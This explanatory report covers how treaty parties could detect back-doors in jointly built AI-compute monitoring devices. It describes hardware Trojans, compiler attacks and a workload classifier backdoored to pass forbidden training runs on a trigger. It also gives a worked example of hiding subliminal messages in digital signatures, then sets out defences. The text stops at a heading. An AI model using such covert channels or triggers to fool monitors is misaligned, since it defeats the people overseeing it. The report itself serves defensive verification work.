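# How treaty parties can check a jointly built AI monitoring system for hidden back-doors

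## What a jointly built monitoring system is and what a back-door in it could do

A jointly built monitoring system is a set of sensors, chips and software, and possibly a trained AI model, that two or more states design together so that each can check whether the others are keeping a treaty. A back-door is a function that someone hides in such a system to make it leak secrets, send false reports or stop working when they choose. States build the system together because they do not trust each other, so each also needs to check the others' share of the work.

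Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They design a monitoring device together, and each installs copies of it in the other's data centres. The device reads records of what the AI chips there have computed and reports whether anyone has broken the limit. The host is the state whose data centre contains the device, and the inspector is the state that relies on its reports. Each state is the host for devices in its own data centres and the inspector for devices in the other's.

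No states are known to run such a system as of December 2026, but researchers have described most of its pieces. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that a data centre keep a register of what its chips did, that the inspector test the register, and that the host then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Some illustrative arithmetic shows how this could work. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 1.4 × 10^18 in an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A host that can account for all but a few million chip-hours has shown that no such run took place on the chips it declared. (All of its chips have to be in the count, because a developer can spread one run over many small sites.)

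The hardware in their account is a secure processor beside each AI chip. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory, which the inspector compares with the work the host declared, and an enclosure around it destroys the chip if there are signs of tampering. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but they judged that most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research.

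### Where someone could plant a back-door

The device first needs a sensor to pick up raw signals: memory snapshots, traffic on the cables between chips, or the power the chips draw. Whoever makes the sensor could build it to drop certain readings. The host has the device on its premises at all times, so even without a back-door it could feed the sensor signals from a harmless dummy workload.

The readings then go to the device's processor, which many companies help to make. One firm designs the circuits, others license ready-made blocks to it or sell it the design software, a factory makes the chip, and another company packages it. A state with influence over any of them could try to add a hardware Trojan, a back-door built into the circuits themselves. The processor runs firmware, the lowest layer of software, which starts the processor and controls what else may run on it. The people who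 write the firmware could hide a back-door in it, and so could anyone with access to the production line where workers load it.

The rest of the software starts as source code that people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into instructions that the processor executes. A doctored compiler can add a back-door during translation, so two delegations could read every line of source code together, agree that it is clean, and still install software that contains a back-door.

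In this example the device also contains a trained model that classifies workloads into types, such as training a large model or answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be difficult using power draw and similar outside measurements, since a state would be trying to defeat it. They expect it to be somewhat easier if the host gives temporary access to its code, which would supply correctly labelled examples. Whoever supplies those examples or trains the classifier could teach it to pass a forbidden run as a permitted one whenever a chosen trigger appears in the readings.

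The last part is the update channel, which engineers need for fixing software faults. Whoever controls it can replace the firmware, the analysis software and the model after everyone has finished inspecting them, so a device that passed inspection could still receive a back-door in a later update.

### What the inspector fears and what the host fears

The inspector fears that the device will report compliance when the host is not complying. The host's engineers helped build it, and they would only need to hide a small function that, when a certain pattern appears in the register, omits the corresponding chip-hours from the total. The inspector would still receive punctual, correctly formatted reports, and would probably be worse off than with no device, because it would have stopped looking elsewhere.

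The host fears that the device will spy, because it must operate close to secrets such as the numerical weights of the host's models, its training methods, and perhaps military work on the same machines. The agreed output may be only a daily report of "compliant" or "not compliant", but a back-door could leak more information, for instance by varying the time at which the report is sent or by using a subliminal channel, which is a message hidden inside a digital signature that still passes every agreed check. The host also fears false alarms, since a device that reports a violation on command would give the other side a pretext.

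In nuclear verification, authentication assures the inspector that the equipment is genuine and reports the truth, and certification assures the host that it reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. The same device must meet both requirements, and they conflict. To authenticate a device, an inspector would like to open it, take it home and examine its memory, but a host that has let the device near its secrets will not want it to leave the building.

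### When the system can also act

The device described so far only produces reports. An enforcement system can also act on a violation, for example by switching off chips. A back-door in an enforcement system is more dangerous because whoever planted it could shut down the other side's computers whenever they chose, possibly in the middle of a crisis. By then, those computers may run a good part of the country's economy. The shutdown would take effect immediately, whereas people who read a false monitoring report may doubt it or ask for an inspection before they act.

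Some devices could be used for both monitoring and enforcement. The secure processor that Scher and Thiergart describe could monitor by saving memory snapshots, and could enforce limits by controlling which other chips its AI chip may communicate with. Even the protective enclosure could be used to disable the chip, because if it destroys the chip when it detects tampering, anyone who can fake the signs of tampering can trigger it. A host would have to count such a device as a possible off-switch, even if the treaty called it a monitoring device.

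### Why "there is no back-door" is so hard to show

Showing that a device contains no back-door is harder than showing that it contains a certain part, which an engineer can point to. She would have to search every place where a back-door could be, including the billions of transistors in a modern chip, the firmware, the compiler, the machine that built the compiler, and perhaps billions of weights in a trained model. She would have to do this without knowing what the back-door looks like, using tools that someone could have tampered with, and her search wouldn't cover later updates.

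Some negative claims can be supported. The register of chip-hours offers a way to support the claim that "no forbidden training run took place here" because such a run would be so large. In the example it needs about 70 million chip-hours, so the inspector can tolerate gaps in the account as long as they add up to much less. But a back-door may need only a few instructions or a handful of extra circuits, so no gap in the inspection is small enough to ignore.

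Another option is to narrow the claim. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposed this for a different problem, checking whether an AI controls weapons on a military drone. Inspecting all of a drone's software is slow and exposes secrets, so CSET suggested marking the subsystems that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force, as "verification zones" and showing only that AI does not control them. This still requires showing that something is absent, but only in a defined part of the software.

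### The basic tools

Engineers draw a trust boundary around the parts of a monitoring system that must be free of back-doors for its reports to be believable. The processor that produces the reports is inside this boundary. The cable that carries them out of the data centre can be outside it if the reports are protected against forgery, because a host that controls the cable could then cut it, which the inspector would notice, but could not alter the reports. When designers move a part outside the boundary, nobody has to prove that the part is free of back-doors.

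A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different result. If both sides inspect a piece of software and record its hash, either can later check in seconds that the device holds the same software. CSET suggests using hashes to preserve code that has passed an inspection. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one they inspected, so it will not reveal a back-door that the inspection missed.

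The device signs each report digitally using a private key, a long number that it never reveals. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this report. This stops forgery in transit, but it doesn't show that the report is true. The signatures are also reliable only if the private key stays inside the device. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

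In remote attestation, a chip that is starting up computes the hash of the code it is loading, signs that hash and sends it to the inspector, who compares it with the hash on record. The inspector can then check remotely which code is running, provided that the circuits that compute and sign the hash do what their designers claim. A hardware Trojan in those circuits could report the hash of the agreed code while the chip ran something else. Scher and Thiergart warned that the protections in existing AI chips may not hold against a well-resourced state.

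Equipment is tamper-evident if any interference with it leaves a trace that an inspector can find, as with a seal that nobody can open and close again unnoticed. CSET describes a sensor that picks up the faint radiation a circuit gives off as it runs code, where a change in the pattern may indicate that the code has changed. All such measures compare the device with its earlier state, so they can reveal later tampering but not a back-door that was already inside when the device was sealed, and they also help protect that back-door from later interference.

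### What governments have proposed so far

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In his proposal, AI would do the checking, whereas CSET uses "AI verification" to mean checking whether a state's AI complies with a treaty. The device in the example fits both meanings.

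The proposal came with very little detail. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, the convention has never had a verification regime, the last major attempt to create one failed in 2001, and an AI system cannot supply inspection powers that the members have not agreed to. The article recommends starting with a one-year voluntary pilot that would look for inconsistencies in public data and in members' annual reports. Even this pilot would miss a lot of information, because 74 of the 113 states that filed reports kept them restricted, according to a 2025 annual report. It is still undecided who would build and run the system, and under what rules. Some governments are likely to resist a system that appears to belong to a single country or company, according to the article. By December 2025, the convention's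 working group had only produced draft reports, which recommended a new group on compliance and verification.

The United States and China have gone further in talking about AI itself, but they have not talked about building anything. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Days later the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

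The agreement left the details for later. Neither government had publicly defined an "incident", and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other. In mid-November it was still unclear whether the channel was operational. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observed that Bessent's latest speech did not address the question. Even a working channel would carry only what each government chose to tell the other. Because it puts no equipment in anyone's data centre, it raises neither the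 host's fear nor the inspector's, but it also gives no independent evidence of what the other side is doing.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, as the Czech site Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails"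 on AI the day after the meeting, without explaining their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group. No public account of its results is known. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the topics Chinese participants had expected: a common grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a role for more countries in the discussion. The list does not include a jointly built monitoring system.

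## The hidden channel found in a missile-counting device

In 1978 an American mathematician worked out how the Soviet Union could hide messages in the reports of a treaty device that the United States was considering. The device was far simpler than a monitor for AI chips, because its report was a single bit that showed the Soviet Union whether a missile silo was full or empty. The messages could be hidden in the digital signature that protected this bit against forgery.

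Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a Carter administration proposal to protect 100 Minuteman missiles from a Soviet first strike by moving them at random among 1,000 silos. Giant trucks would drive between the silos, and observers would be unable to tell which trucks carried a missile. The Soviet Union would then have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of destroying the missiles. But it also would not know whether the United States had hidden 100 missiles or several hundred, so it needed a way to count them without learning where they were.

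Klaus Schmeh, who writes about the history of codes, describes the proposed solution on ScienceBlogs. The defence company TRW developed it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for codes and signals intelligence. Each silo would hold a sealed computer unit that could destroy itself and whose design both countries had agreed on. The unit would contain sensors to detect a missile, a transmitter, and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. In terms of the AI example, the United States was the host and the Soviet Union was the inspector.

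To count the missiles, the Soviet side would supply a serial number and one other value for each silo. American staff would enter these into the unit, which would output "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum. The result would go to Moscow through a US monitoring facility, and only the Americans would know which silo it came from. If more than 100 of the 1,000 results were "missile", the United States would have broken the agreement.

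All the experts had approved this protocol by the time it reached Sandia National Laboratories, which was helping to design the hardware. Gustavus Simmons worked there. Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons* recounts that he had earlier led the group that developed the first permissive action link, a lock that stops unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Sandia was not responsible for the project's cryptography, but Simmons saw that the Soviet module could put extra information into its answers without the Americans noticing.

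Ten hidden bits in each "missile" answer would have been enough to identify the silo, because ten bits can take 2^10 = 1,024 different values and there were 1,000 silos. The Soviet Union would then have had 100 targets instead of 1,000. The module could only have leaked a silo's number if someone had put it in, and none of the accounts fully explains how that would have happened. One possible source is the serial number that the Soviet side supplied for each silo, which American staff would have typed in.

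### Authentication without secrecy

The host wanted to read everything that left the silo, to be sure that it contained only the agreed bit. The inspector wanted to be sure that the answer came from the unit, not the host. An ordinary cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, cannot meet both demands, because a host that has the key to read messages can also use it to forge them.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes "authentication without secrecy", which engineers had considered for verifying a nuclear test ban. One version keeps the ordinary cipher but gives the host each key only after the message has gone out. The host must trust the inspector until the key arrives, and can then read the message. A better version uses a cipher with two keys, in which the sealed unit encrypts with a secret key and the host receives a different key that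 can only decrypt. The host can therefore read every message before passing it on but cannot create new ones.

The inspector checks that a message is genuine by decrypting it and looking for an expected pattern. In Simmons's example, the pattern is 16 zeros after 48 bits of information, and the inspector treats any message without the zeros as a forgery. If the host makes up an encrypted message at random, it decrypts to 64 more or less random bits, and the chance that the last 16 are all zeros is 1 in 65,536.

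### One hidden bit from a second key

The host can miss a hidden channel because it checks what a message decrypts to, and many ciphers allow more than one encrypted version of the same message. The unit could secretly have two encryption keys that produce different encrypted versions of a message, both of which the host's single decryption key turns back into the same message. The unit could then use one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1.

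The host decrypts the message, finds what it expected and passes it on. The inspector also decrypts it, then re-encrypts the result with each of the two secret keys to see which one produced the message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He argued that, under reasonable conditions, detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

A cipher devised by the computer scientist Michael Rabin shows how this can happen. It rests on square roots in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after a division counts. With a divisor of 77, for example, 2 and 9 both have the square 4, because 9 × 9 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4. To send the open message 4, a unit can transmit either 2 or 9. The host squares either number and gets 4. (In real use, the number in place of 77 is too large for the host to factor, so the host cannot work out square roots and forge messages.) *Information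 Hiding*, an annotated bibliography, summarises a later account in which Simmons pointed out that the Soviet Union could have chosen Rabin's cipher for the silos and sent the address one bit at a time.

This form of the trick makes messages easier to forge. A second key doubles the number of encrypted messages that the inspector will accept as genuine, so the chance of a successful forgery in the 16-zero example rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 32,768. Each further hidden bit doubles that chance again. Hiding a full ten-bit address in one message would leave only six bits of protection, so one random forgery in 64 would succeed.

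### A worked example with a digital signature

Digital signatures removed that drawback. Simmons's 1985 paper used two recent signature schemes, one of which another mathematician broke within a week of the talk. The other was the ElGamal scheme, in which a signed message consists of three numbers of about the same length. Simmons calculated that a third of the bits carry the message, a third authenticate it, and a third are spare. The spare bits come from a random number that the signer picks afresh for each signature. He proposed using the hidden message in place of the random number.

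The scheme starts with a prime number p and a number w that everyone knows. The signer has a secret key u and publishes k, the remainder when w^u is divided by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r that shares no factor with p − 1 and computes x = w^r mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The signer then finds a number y that satisfies

m = u·x + r·y mod (p − 1).

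The signature is the pair x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that k^x × x^y equals w^m mod p. The check works because k is w^u and x is w^r, so the left side is w raised to the power u·x + r·y, and the signer chose y to make that power equivalent to m.

In a small example, p = 11, w = 2 and the secret key is u = 3, so the public key is k = 2^3 = 8. The open message is m = 2 and the hidden message is 7. The unit uses 7 as its "random" number and computes 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 11, so x = 7. It is a coincidence that x equals the hidden message here. The unit then solves 2 = 3 × 7 + 7y mod 10 for y. Since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 10, 7y must also leave 1 for the total to leave 2. This works with y = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21. The signature is x = 7, y = 3.

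The host checks the signature with the public key. Both 8^7 and 7^3 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 11, and the product of these remainders is 4. This matches w^m = 2^2 = 4, so the signature is valid.

A receiver who knows the secret key can recover the hidden message, r. He computes m − u·x = 2 − 21 = −19, which is equivalent to 1 mod 10. This must equal r × y mod 10, and y is 3, so r is 7, the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 10. With a prime as small as 11, the host could also find r by trying every possibility, but with primes hundreds of digits long, there is no known practical way to find it on an ordinary computer.

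In this example r must share no factor with 10, so the hidden number can be 1, 3, 7 or 9. For the open message 2, these give the signatures (2, 6), (8, 6), (7, 3) and (6, 6), and a choice among four signatures can carry two bits. In the abstract of *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons put the capacity at full size at potentially a couple of hundred bits per signature for the most popular schemes.

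The damage from a hidden channel in an AI monitoring device would depend on how often the device signs reports. At 200 hidden bits per signature, one report a day would leak about 9 kilobytes a year. That is far too little to steal a large model's weights, but it could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in two days. One report a second would leak about 2 megabytes a day.

The ElGamal channel requires the receiver to know the signer's secret key, which also lets the receiver forge the signer's messages. Moscow might have accepted this for a module it had built itself, but the answers would have been weaker evidence, because Moscow could have signed a "missile" answer that no silo had sent. Anderson explains that designers of seismic sensors for a test ban wanted the equipment to generate its keys only after both sides had sealed it. This also stopped a country from disowning a genuine report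 by claiming that a defector had taken the key.

Sealing in the key doesn't close every hidden channel. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a later US scheme developed from ElGamal, a unit can try random numbers until ten agreed positions in the signature match the bits to be sent. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and the receiver can read the bits without any secret key. An abstract by Simmons, posted to a mailing list by May (1993) in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, describes two other channels that don't help the receiver forge signatures, though they carry fewer bits and need more computation. Simmons called the DSA the most hospitable setting yet found for hidden messages. According to *Information Hiding*, Anderson and three colleagues later disagreed and showed that the DSA's design keeps the capacity low.

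### The NSA's answer and the conflicting accounts

According to Schmeh's ScienceBlogs post, which relies on a chapter by Simmons, the NSA thought Simmons's method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent in practice. The NSA was partly right, since a better choice of signature scheme would have closed this channel. But the approved plan let the Soviet Union choose its own cipher, and people can't act to prevent a leak they haven't noticed. In a comment on the post, a reader of Simmons's chapter suggested that the Americans had left the choice open hoping to learn about Soviet cryptography.

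The United States never used the scheme. Schmeh reports that Simmons attributed this to its high cost, not the flaw. Anderson writes that a later treaty on medium-range missiles instead let the Soviet side name 20 silos, which the Americans would uncover for satellites to see. This sampling requires no electronics in the silos, but it gives weaker evidence. If the United States had secretly kept 200 missiles among 1,000 silos instead of 100, a random sample of 20 silos would still have shown two or fewer missiles about one time in five. The Soviet side would need several rounds of sampling to make cheating risky.

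The accounts disagree about the background. Simmons wrote that the missiles were Minutemen. Schmeh says that the SALT II arms treaty limited the United States to 100 of them in 1,000 launch sites, but one of his readers objected that the treaty required no such cut. The reader seems to be right. SALT II, signed in 1979, capped each side's total launchers at 2,400, and the United States already had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, each in its own silo. The reader suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the MX, a newer missile that the Carter administration planned to move between shelters. But the best-known version of that plan had 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, so it doesn't match the figures of 100 missiles and 1,000 sites either.

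Accounts of the cryptography also differ. Schmeh describes a checksum from the Soviet module, whereas the summary in *Information Hiding* describes a Russian cipher followed by an American one. These accounts all go back to Simmons, who wrote his chapter nearly 20 years later and, according to Schmeh, included diagrams from old notes that he no longer understood. He had first published the idea in 1983 as a story about two prisoners plotting an escape while a warden watches, to get around a US ban on publishing such work. The missile numbers and the exact protocol are therefore uncertain, but the hidden channel itself is not, because anyone can check the arithmetic and Simmons had already written in his 1985 paper that he first thought of it as a way to cheat in treaty verification.

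### Closing the channel

One remedy is a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature, so the signer can't hide information in the choice of signature. The simplest form of RSA has this property. For example, if the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, a signature is valid if its cube leaves the message as the remainder after division by 33. The signature for the message 2 is 29, since 29^3 = 24,389 leaves a remainder of 2, and no other number below 33 would be valid. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) proves more generally that schemes with unique signatures resist this kind of tampering, as long as every signature the device produces is valid. It also shows that whole classes of schemes that use random numbers can be attacked.

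The host still has to check the public key. If the Soviet module had used 77 instead of 33, both 1 and 23 would have been valid signatures for the message 1, because both of their cubes leave a remainder of 1. A modulus (the 33 in this example) of realistic size would be too large for the host to factor to check for this problem, but the host could rule it out by demanding an exponent (the 3) that is a prime larger than the modulus. The host would also have to watch for random padding, which again lets the signer choose between valid signatures. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* notes that designers often add padding to RSA to block attacks on its simplest form. Hashing the message in a fixed way can block those attacks without randomness.

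The designers may specify a fixed rule for deriving the signer's "random" number from the message, but a doctored module can ignore it. If other numbers would also produce valid signatures, the host's ordinary check will not reveal that the module broke the rule.

The other remedy keeps the random number but lets the host supply part of it. With the ElGamal numbers used earlier, the module first picks 3 and sends the host 2^3 = 8. The host replies with a random number of its own, say 9. The module must now use 3 × 9 = 27, which is equivalent to 7 mod 10, so x has to be 7. The host can confirm this without learning the module's 3, by checking that 8^9 leaves 7 after division by 11. With x fixed at 7, only one value of y will pass, so the module has no choice left. (Some proposals for training an AI model jointly use random numbers from both sides for a similar reason.)

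A receiver with the secret key can still recover the 7, but it no longer carries a message because the host's 9 has scrambled the module's choice of 3. The host must keep its 9 secret, since a receiver who knew it could work out the module's 3. The host also must not learn the complete random number, r = 7. Anyone who knows r can solve the signing equation for the secret key, u = 3, and a host with that key could forge reports. Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries describes signatures that let a checker confirm which random seed the signer used, but ElGamal's random number has to stay hidden from the host.

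The module could still leak information by stopping before it finishes signing. After receiving the host's number, it can work out the signature and fake a fault if the signature doesn't contain the bit to be sent. Forcing one chosen bit into each signature takes about one faked fault per signature on average, and forcing ten takes about 1,000, which the host would notice. *Information Hiding* summarises work by Burmester and colleagues that raises this problem. They proposed a coin-flipping protocol that they believed had no hidden channel as long as the parties did not run it twice in a row.

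Refusal is a problem for unique signatures too. The host can stop invalid signatures from leaving the site, and it can send every report at a fixed time so that delays carry no information, but a missing report still carries information. A module built to break down only in full silos would draw repair crews to those silos, where satellites could see them. In the abstract of *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons asked whether a channel with no hidden capacity was a contradiction in terms. According to *Information Hiding*, he proposed a more modest standard, under which a channel counts as free of hidden messages if what the receiver gets looks no different from random noise.

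Both remedies also protect only the signature. A one-bit answer has no room for extra information, but the seismic sensors would have sent around 100 million bits a day. A doctored sensor could have hidden an address in tiny changes to its readings. To look for such hidden functions, designers proposed that one country build several identical devices and let the other choose some to take apart.

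## The case for building and checking the system together

Letting the other side take apart a few randomly chosen devices was a sensible precaution for a Cold War seismic sensor, but it is a much weaker one for an advanced chip, which has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that no known method can image such a chip without destroying it, and that nobody can prove the destroyed chip was identical to the ones still in use. The report concludes that a state can trust an advanced chip only if it took part in making it. A later section covers chip inspection in detail.

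Joint production of the AI chips themselves looks unlikely. Designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and their home governments would see the loss of those secrets as an economic and perhaps a military threat. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a design in which neither side has to trust the AI chips. The two sides would put ordinary AI chips in sealed enclosures and route everything that enters or leaves through a small, jointly built device. This device doesn't need the newest manufacturing process, so they could make it in an older factory with fewer trade secrets. They would also write its software together, or publish it for anyone to examine.

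The report estimates that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. This estimate assumes that the treaty may have to cover computers used by armies and intelligence agencies, and that small data centres matter as much as large ones.

### A small trusted device around an untrusted chip

The most developed design of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. David Dalrymple came up with the original concept, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports on it. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and outside systems, reads the data and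 instructions passing in either direction, and can encrypt whatever leaves.

To check compliance with the treaty limit of 10^26 operations, each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own AI chip and exchange signed counts with the others. Together they would produce one signed statement that no model had exceeded the limit. The inspector would not see the model or even the exact count.

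The AI chip could still contain a hardware Trojan, such as hidden circuits that its manufacturer added to copy out the weights of any model it runs. These circuits would have to send the weights through the guarantee processor, which would encrypt them so that only an agreed recipient could read them. The AI chip might also misreport what it had computed. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests that the guarantee processor could catch this by repeating a small part of the work. To repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

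The trusted parts are hard to keep simple here, because a processor with that much power is no longer a trivial chip. A modern network card, which Petrie and Aarne consider a good place for the guarantee processor, handles up to 100 gigabytes a second, and Harack and colleagues leave open whether hardware that both sides can trust could keep up with such traffic. One option is to put the enclosure around a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work on the same task. The trusted device would then handle only the traffic between pods, but an inspector might have to be present whenever a technician opened the pod to replace a faulty chip.

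How soon the device could be ready depends on where it goes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the guarantee processor into their AI chips, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Adding it to existing machines, for example by swapping the network card, would be faster. Harack and colleagues write that designing, building and installing external devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, but this looks optimistic because they also list many unanswered questions about cost and difficulty.

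The enclosure may be the hardest part. If it detects tampering, it erases the secret keys inside, and the parties can also choose to have it blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could use it as the remote off-switch that a host fears. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest US government rating for physical protection. These products protect cryptographic processors, and engineers would have to adapt them to AI chips, which have a different shape and give off a lot of heat. Attackers have broken an older IBM model.

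### Who designs and makes the shared parts

The cheapest option is to review a design that already exists. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in the third FlexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that commercial security chips are usually a poor choice because companies rush them to market and don't design them to withstand a hostile state. Aarne and Petrie prefer open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip whose design anyone can read.

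A very suspicious state may insist on a new design. Engineers from both sides would then have to justify every choice to each other, and if nobody could explain why a component had to be a certain way, they would change it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most useful for the tamper-proof enclosure. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software or a chip's logic meets its specification, but they have no comparable method for an enclosure.

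If the two sides can't work together that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. A back-door in one processor could not forge a report by itself, but whoever planted it could shut the device down by making the processors disagree. A third processor would allow a majority vote, if the parties could find a country to supply it that neither suspects of working for the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could design the enclosures that hold the other side's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to break.

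The factory also needs monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose that its machines should block any other design unless an international official approves it, that staff from each bloc should always be present, and that a different organisation should test the chips. Inspectors would also take about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing, and would physically image some of these. If someone had slipped 1,000 bad devices into the supply, the sample would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one. That chance falls to under 10% with 100 bad devices, and to 0.1% with one. Inspectors would also have to recognise the bad device. Sampling offers some protection against evading a limit on training, because that would take many bad devices, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may take only one. Their partial remedy is to distribute the devices at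 random, so that a saboteur can't predict where the bad ones will go.

### From source code to a running machine

Joint review of the software starts with the source code, and is only realistic if the code is short. The seL4 kernel, an open-source program that controls what other software on a machine may do, had about 8,700 lines of C code when its developers proved in 2009 that the code matched its specification. The whole project took around 20 person-years. The Linux kernel, by comparison, has tens of millions of lines.

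Once the delegations have agreed on the source, neither will want to compile it on the other's computers, so each can compile it on its own and they can compare hashes of the resulting programs. Normally the hashes would differ even if nobody had cheated, because build tools often record the time, folder names and the order in which they read the files. A reproducible build removes these differences so that the same source gives the same program, bit for bit, on any computer. The developers of Tor Browser and Debian, a version of Linux, have worked this way for more than a decade.

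With a reproducible build, if someone adds a back-door on one side's build computer, that side's hash changes and the other side notices. But both delegations have to use the same version of the same compiler. If that compiler contains a back-door, both will produce the same doctored program, and the hashes will match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how bad this could be in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He first changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he added a second one, which relied on the fact that people normally use a compiler to compile its own next version. Whenever the doctored compiler compiled a compiler's source code, it inserted both changes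 into the result. Thompson could then delete both changes from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the doctored compiler got another doctored compiler, and could not discover this by reading the source.

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published an answer in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler unrelated to the first. Suppose the American delegation supplies compiler A with its source code, and the Chinese delegation supplies compiler B. Both delegations want to know whether the working copy of A comes from that source code.

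They first use B to compile A's source, producing A1. A1's instructions differ from A's because the two compilers translate in different styles, but it should do the same job, just as two good translations of a recipe should produce the same cake. They then use A1 to compile A's source again, producing A2. If A is clean and was built from the same source using itself, A2 must match it bit for bit, because A1 and A follow the same rules for translating. If A contains Thompson's attack, it would have inserted the tricks into itself, but A1 would not insert them into A2, because B built A1 from the clean source. The hashes of A and A2 would then differ. Wheeler used the method successfully on GCC, a widely used compiler, and it also detected a deliberate attack of this kind in a Lisp compiler.

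Compiler B can have back-doors of its own, as long as it lacks the particular one that would recognise A's source and insert the same tricks. This suits two rivals well, because a saboteur would have to corrupt both countries' compilers in a coordinated way. The delegations should also run the test on different makes of computer, in case one of them has been doctored. A match shows only that compiler A corresponds to its source, so the delegations still have to read that source.

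The delegations now have a program and an agreed hash, and remote attestation can show whether a device in the other country is running that program. This requires each layer of software to check the one above it, starting with a small piece of code that nobody can change. The host could still attack the device physically. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply at the instant the chip checks a signature, so that the chip accepts unapproved firmware. Designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check several times.

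Some AI chips already offer attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of features that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this is good enough for checking commercial models, but that relying on it against a determined effort by the United States or China would be foolhardy.

Later updates have to go through the same steps. Each device would hold a public key from each side and reject any update without both signatures, so neither side could add a back-door alone after the inspection. It should also reject old versions, or the host could reinstall one with a known flaw. But requiring both signatures gives each side a veto, so when someone finds a flaw, the side that benefits from it can delay the repair by questioning the new code. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could block their AI chips unless they receive regular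 updates, for instance every three months. Either side could then stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. A system that only monitors can avoid this by letting the old version keep running and report its age.

### Training the model on the record

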